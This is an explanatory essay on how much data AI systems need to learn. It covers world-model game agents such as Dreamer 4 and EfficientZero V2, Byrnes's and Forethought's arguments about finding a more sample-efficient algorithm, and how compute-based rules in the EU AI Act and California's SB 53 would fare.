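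Many of the difficult games require a program to explore a maze or carry out a long series of actions before scoring any points. A world model can't help much with a reward the program has never come across. People start with useful guesses, such as that a key opens a door, and Dubey and colleagues' experiment showed that people are much slower without these guesses. Designers can partly make up for a program's lack of such guesses by rewarding it for finding anything new. Agent57, an earlier DeepMind system that used such rewards, beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a larger Atari collection, though it needed far more play.

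The program saves data by doing more computation. Each training step uses 256 stored moves, and the program takes about one training step per real move, so it uses each move about 256 times on average. On a simulated walking task, 100,000 training steps took 2.7 hours on a server with eight high-end graphics cards. That is a modest amount of computing, but the network had only 1.3 million parameters.

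### Minecraft from recordings

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, applied the idea to a much richer game. Their system, Dreamer 4, had to find diamonds in Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It trained on 2,541 hours of recorded human play and did not play the real game until the test, so its training left out the part of the loop in which a system acts and learns from the result.

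Dreamer 4 first learned to predict video of the game from the players' actions. It then learned to imitate the players and predict rewards, and then practised inside its own simulation. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, it made a stone pickaxe over 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. It found diamonds in 0.7% of the games. No earlier system trained only on recordings had found any.

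OpenAI's earlier system, VPT, had learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube video, about 100 times as much, and rarely got beyond making sticks. Imagination accounts for only part of this difference, though. The 2,541 hours came from paid players whose key presses were recorded, whereas a program had to guess the key presses in the YouTube videos. A modern imitation learner trained only on the paid players' recordings also did better than VPT, without a world model.

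A fairer comparison is with Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images, which Hafner and colleagues fine-tuned on the same recordings. The fine-tuned model made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Dreamer 4 did nearly three times as well without Gemma's large general corpus, though only at Minecraft.

Dreamer 4 learned mostly from video. When the researchers removed the key presses from all but 100 hours of the recordings, it kept 85% of its full score on one measure of how well it predicted the effects of actions, and its score on another didn't fall at all. This is promising for robotics, where video is plentiful but records of exact movements are scarce. Dreamer 4 still needs the video, though, and 2,541 hours at 20 frames a second and 256 tokens a frame is about 47 billion tokens for a single game.

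*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier version, DreamerV3, was the first program to find diamonds from scratch without human data, and that its larger models needed less experience than its smaller ones. DreamerV3 played for about 1,400 hours, with simplified controls for crafting. VPT with reinforcement learning had also found diamonds, but it needed 194,000 hours of play in addition to the videos.

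Dreamer 4 has 2 billion parameters, and Hafner and colleagues trained their models on 256 to 1,024 of Google's specialised AI chips. Scaling up a world model is therefore expensive even for one game.

### Why this hasn't replaced text

Neither system uses language. Hafner and colleagues list language understanding, long-term memory and training on general internet video as future work. Their simulator's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, so a player who walks away from a house may return to find a different one.

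Open-ended work is also much harder to simulate than a game. To practise negotiating a contract in simulation, a system would need a model that predicts what the other side will say. The best simulators of conversation are language models, which learned to do this from large corpora. Developers already use them this way on a small scale, for example to play the customer while another model practises customer service.

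The system also needs a way to measure whether an imagined attempt succeeded. Atari games provide a score. For Minecraft, the researchers used events in the recordings to define rewards for 20 tasks, and a fixed sequence of prompts guided Dreamer 4 through those tasks towards the diamonds. Nobody has a comparable list of tasks and rewards for running a business.

Developers have less need for a simulator in mathematics and programming, where success is easy to check, because running the real program takes few resources and gives exact results. World models are most useful where real attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous. Language models can also write their own simulators when the rules are simple enough, as Zeng and colleagues' agents did for the ARC-AGI-3 games, but those models had already undergone large-scale pretraining.

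### Whether a far better algorithm exists

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks current methods are far from what the brain does. He expects that human-level AI running at human speed will need roughly one gaming graphics card, even to train from scratch. He bases this guess mainly on his view of which computations the brain performs, with sample efficiency as supporting evidence.

Byrnes concludes that no known general-purpose learning program could drive like a person after training on the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours in a car. The 18 years of material stand in for what a teenager has already learned before starting to drive. If such a program existed, using it would have been a much easier way to build a self-driving car than the one Waymo and Tesla chose.

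One reply is that the computer in the car is too small. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at half a byte each, whereas the brain has 150 trillion synapses. A smaller network needs more data to reach the same standard. That could explain part of the gap, but it doesn't explain why nobody has demonstrated a system that learns from little data in a data centre, where memory is much less of a constraint. Waymo and Tesla already train their software inside learned simulators, so a world model alone evidently isn't enough to close the gap.

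The known ways to save data mostly use more computation, which is a broader objection to Byrnes's forecast. EfficientZero V2 replays and simulates, the Slowrun models make hundreds of passes through their text, and synthetic documents take computation to write. The benefit of pre-pretraining on cellular automata, which had looked like an exception, largely disappeared in Stern and colleagues' tests. If this pattern holds, human-level sample efficiency will require more computation than today's training runs use, far more than a gaming card can provide.

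Byrnes has a good answer to part of this. Imagined practice takes time away from real experience, because someone who is replaying a memory or planning a chess move pays little attention to anything else. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, played 40 million games against itself. Even if it needed only 100 of them to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest, Byrnes would still count all 40 million when comparing it with a person. On this view, EfficientZero V2 gets more practice than its two hours suggest, and world models have closed less of the gap than their scores suggest.

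The pattern in known methods is also limited evidence about unknown ones, because developers had plenty of text until recently and little reason to look for methods that need less. The brain is proof that some physical system can learn from much less data, and the genome is small enough that its basic design must be fairly compact.

Byrnes's forecast that a single gaming card would be enough nevertheless seems optimistic. At one byte per synapse, the brain's connections would take up 150 terabytes, nearly 5,000 times the 32 gigabytes on a top gaming card. The forecast requires either that most of these connections do nothing an AI system would need, or that a computer can store the same information far more compactly. This is possible, since many synapses control the body and biology is often wasteful, but a difference of several thousand times is a lot to explain.

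Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Byrnes that current AI lacks something fundamental, and concludes that human-level AI is far off because nobody knows how to supply it. Their views differ in what they suggest about the future, since a compact algorithm could take decades to find and then spread within months. Bouchard's conclusion depends on the search being slow, and AI systems are now doing some of it.

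### AI researchers looking for the algorithm

The research organisation Forethought examines what happens if AI takes over AI research. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that automated researchers could find a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as people. It describes four routes:

- training methods that learn more from each example
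- in-context learning that works over much longer periods and builds up new internal concepts
- synthetic data, including practice in imagination
- a large parallel search for an entirely new approach

Forethought considers in-context learning likely to work and is unsure whether training from scratch will match people.

An algorithm that researchers discover on digital tasks might fail in a hospital or factory, but Forethought argues that learning algorithms transfer between subjects much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm learned both. Researchers designed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robots.

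Those examples are good evidence that an algorithm can work in new subjects, but weaker evidence that it will be equally sample-efficient there. EfficientZero V2 scored almost 14 times the human level on Breakout and zero on Freeway, though both are Atari games. Researchers would at least notice such failures, and Forethought expects them to test each algorithm on tasks very different from the ones they used to develop it.

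The new system would still have to learn each job. Forethought estimates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would supply about 300 years of experience. Current methods might need far more data than that, but it is still much more than a handful of examples. Many companies would refuse to share records that could help competitors. Forethought suggests that an AI company could buy the data at a high price, or train a separate model that only the supplier may use.

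Forethought expects data to slow the research in two ways. Today's models learned how the Transformer works partly from the millions of posts and programs people have written about it, and a technique that an AI system invents would have no such literature. Training data would also be harder to improve once AI surpassed the best experts, since nobody could write better examples for it to copy. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time the process takes.

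The weakest step in the argument is an earlier one, in which AI trained with today's data-hungry methods must become good enough at research to find the algorithm. Forethought acknowledges that a lack of data might significantly delay this, because there is plenty of code to learn from but much less material that shows good judgement about which experiments to run.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel describes much the same plan at the leading laboratories, which hope to automate AI research and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. He thinks data-intensive training can transform a lot of work even before then, because developers can spread its cost over many uses.

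Patel still expected this approach to leave many jobs to people, and was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026. Earlier in 2026, Patel had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In November, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI might match the best human AI researchers within about two years and experts in all other fields by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

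The new timetable is compatible with Patel's earlier account of how much data current models need, but it makes that need look more temporary, since a system as good as the best researchers could work on reducing it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has similarly written that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, overfeed.news reports. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), OpenAI's agents independently completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and its coding agent Codex has contributed to pretraining research.

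However, an advance in pretraining doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of data used. The recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss that Cotra and Denain analysed could have come from more text, larger models or better methods. Developers who learn to get more from each token may also still use all their data to build a better model.

### Companies betting on another approach

Some researchers have left mainstream AI research to look for such an algorithm. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes that neural networks were once unfashionable. By 1971 most of the field preferred to write rules by hand, and AI researchers later spent years turning doctors' knowledge of infections into hundreds of if-then statements. Today every large language model is a neural network. This history is a reason to take unpopular methods seriously, although most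 of them stay unpopular because they don't work.

Flapping Airplanes launched in January 2026 with $180 million in funding and aims to train models on far less data. Ndea, which François Chollet co-founded in 2025, combines neural networks with program synthesis, in which a system searches for a short program that explains its examples. This suits ARC puzzles because each has a short hidden rule. It is less obvious how it would help with word meanings or a country's history, which have no short description.

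Q Labs has published some of the clearest measurements through its NanoGPT Slowrun, which uses less text but far more computation. None of these companies appears to have published a general-purpose model that learned from only about as much language as a person does.

### Who could train such a system

If a new algorithm needed less data but more computation, the companies with the largest data centres would benefit most. They could train on text they had licensed or written themselves, and publishers would have less bargaining power. A human-sized corpus is only about 1,500 books, so a developer could afford to pay for all of them. Hospitals and speakers of small languages could also gain from models trained on records that are now too few to be useful, if they or someone else could pay for the computation.

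If the algorithm also saved computation, as Byrnes expects, universities, small firms and individuals could train capable systems, as well as criminals. An algorithm is also hard to keep secret, because employees can remember the main idea and share it elsewhere.

In either case, demand for large corpora might not disappear. A system that learned as efficiently as a person from 1,500 books would know roughly what was in those books. A company that wanted one product to answer questions about tax law, Portuguese grammar and obscure museums would still have to supply the facts, through training or a searchable database.

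### What rules would still catch

Several laws use the amount of training computation to identify the models that need the most scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 defines frontier models by a threshold of 10^26 operations. These thresholds would still work fairly well if a new algorithm needed less data but more computation.

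A system trained on a gaming card would fall below the compute thresholds. A good card can do roughly 10^14 operations a second, so it would take about 3,000 years to reach the EU's threshold. Better algorithms may already be weakening the higher threshold, since most Claude models released in 2026 stayed below it.

A limit on loss would deal with some of this, since a model that reached a very low loss with little computation would still exceed the limit. thezvi quotes a commentator who prefers limits on loss to limits on computation for this reason. Aubard (2026) explains in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* that Pachocki proposes combining loss with other indicators to set limits for all laboratories.

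However, a system that learned the way people do could also avoid this limit. People are much worse than language models at predicting the next token, so a very capable system with a human-like algorithm might have a high loss, or its loss might be impossible to measure.

Rules about data would also become much less effective. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Authors would still find this summary useful, but it would reveal little about what a sample-efficient system could do. Removing dangerous material from a corpus would offer less protection if the finished system could learn the same information from one manual.

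Regulators can test a finished system however it was trained. The AI Act partly allows for this, because the European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities even if it falls below the computation threshold. But regulators have to know that a model exists before they can test it. A training run in a large data centre is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, whereas a run on a gaming card would be hard to distinguish from ordinary gaming.
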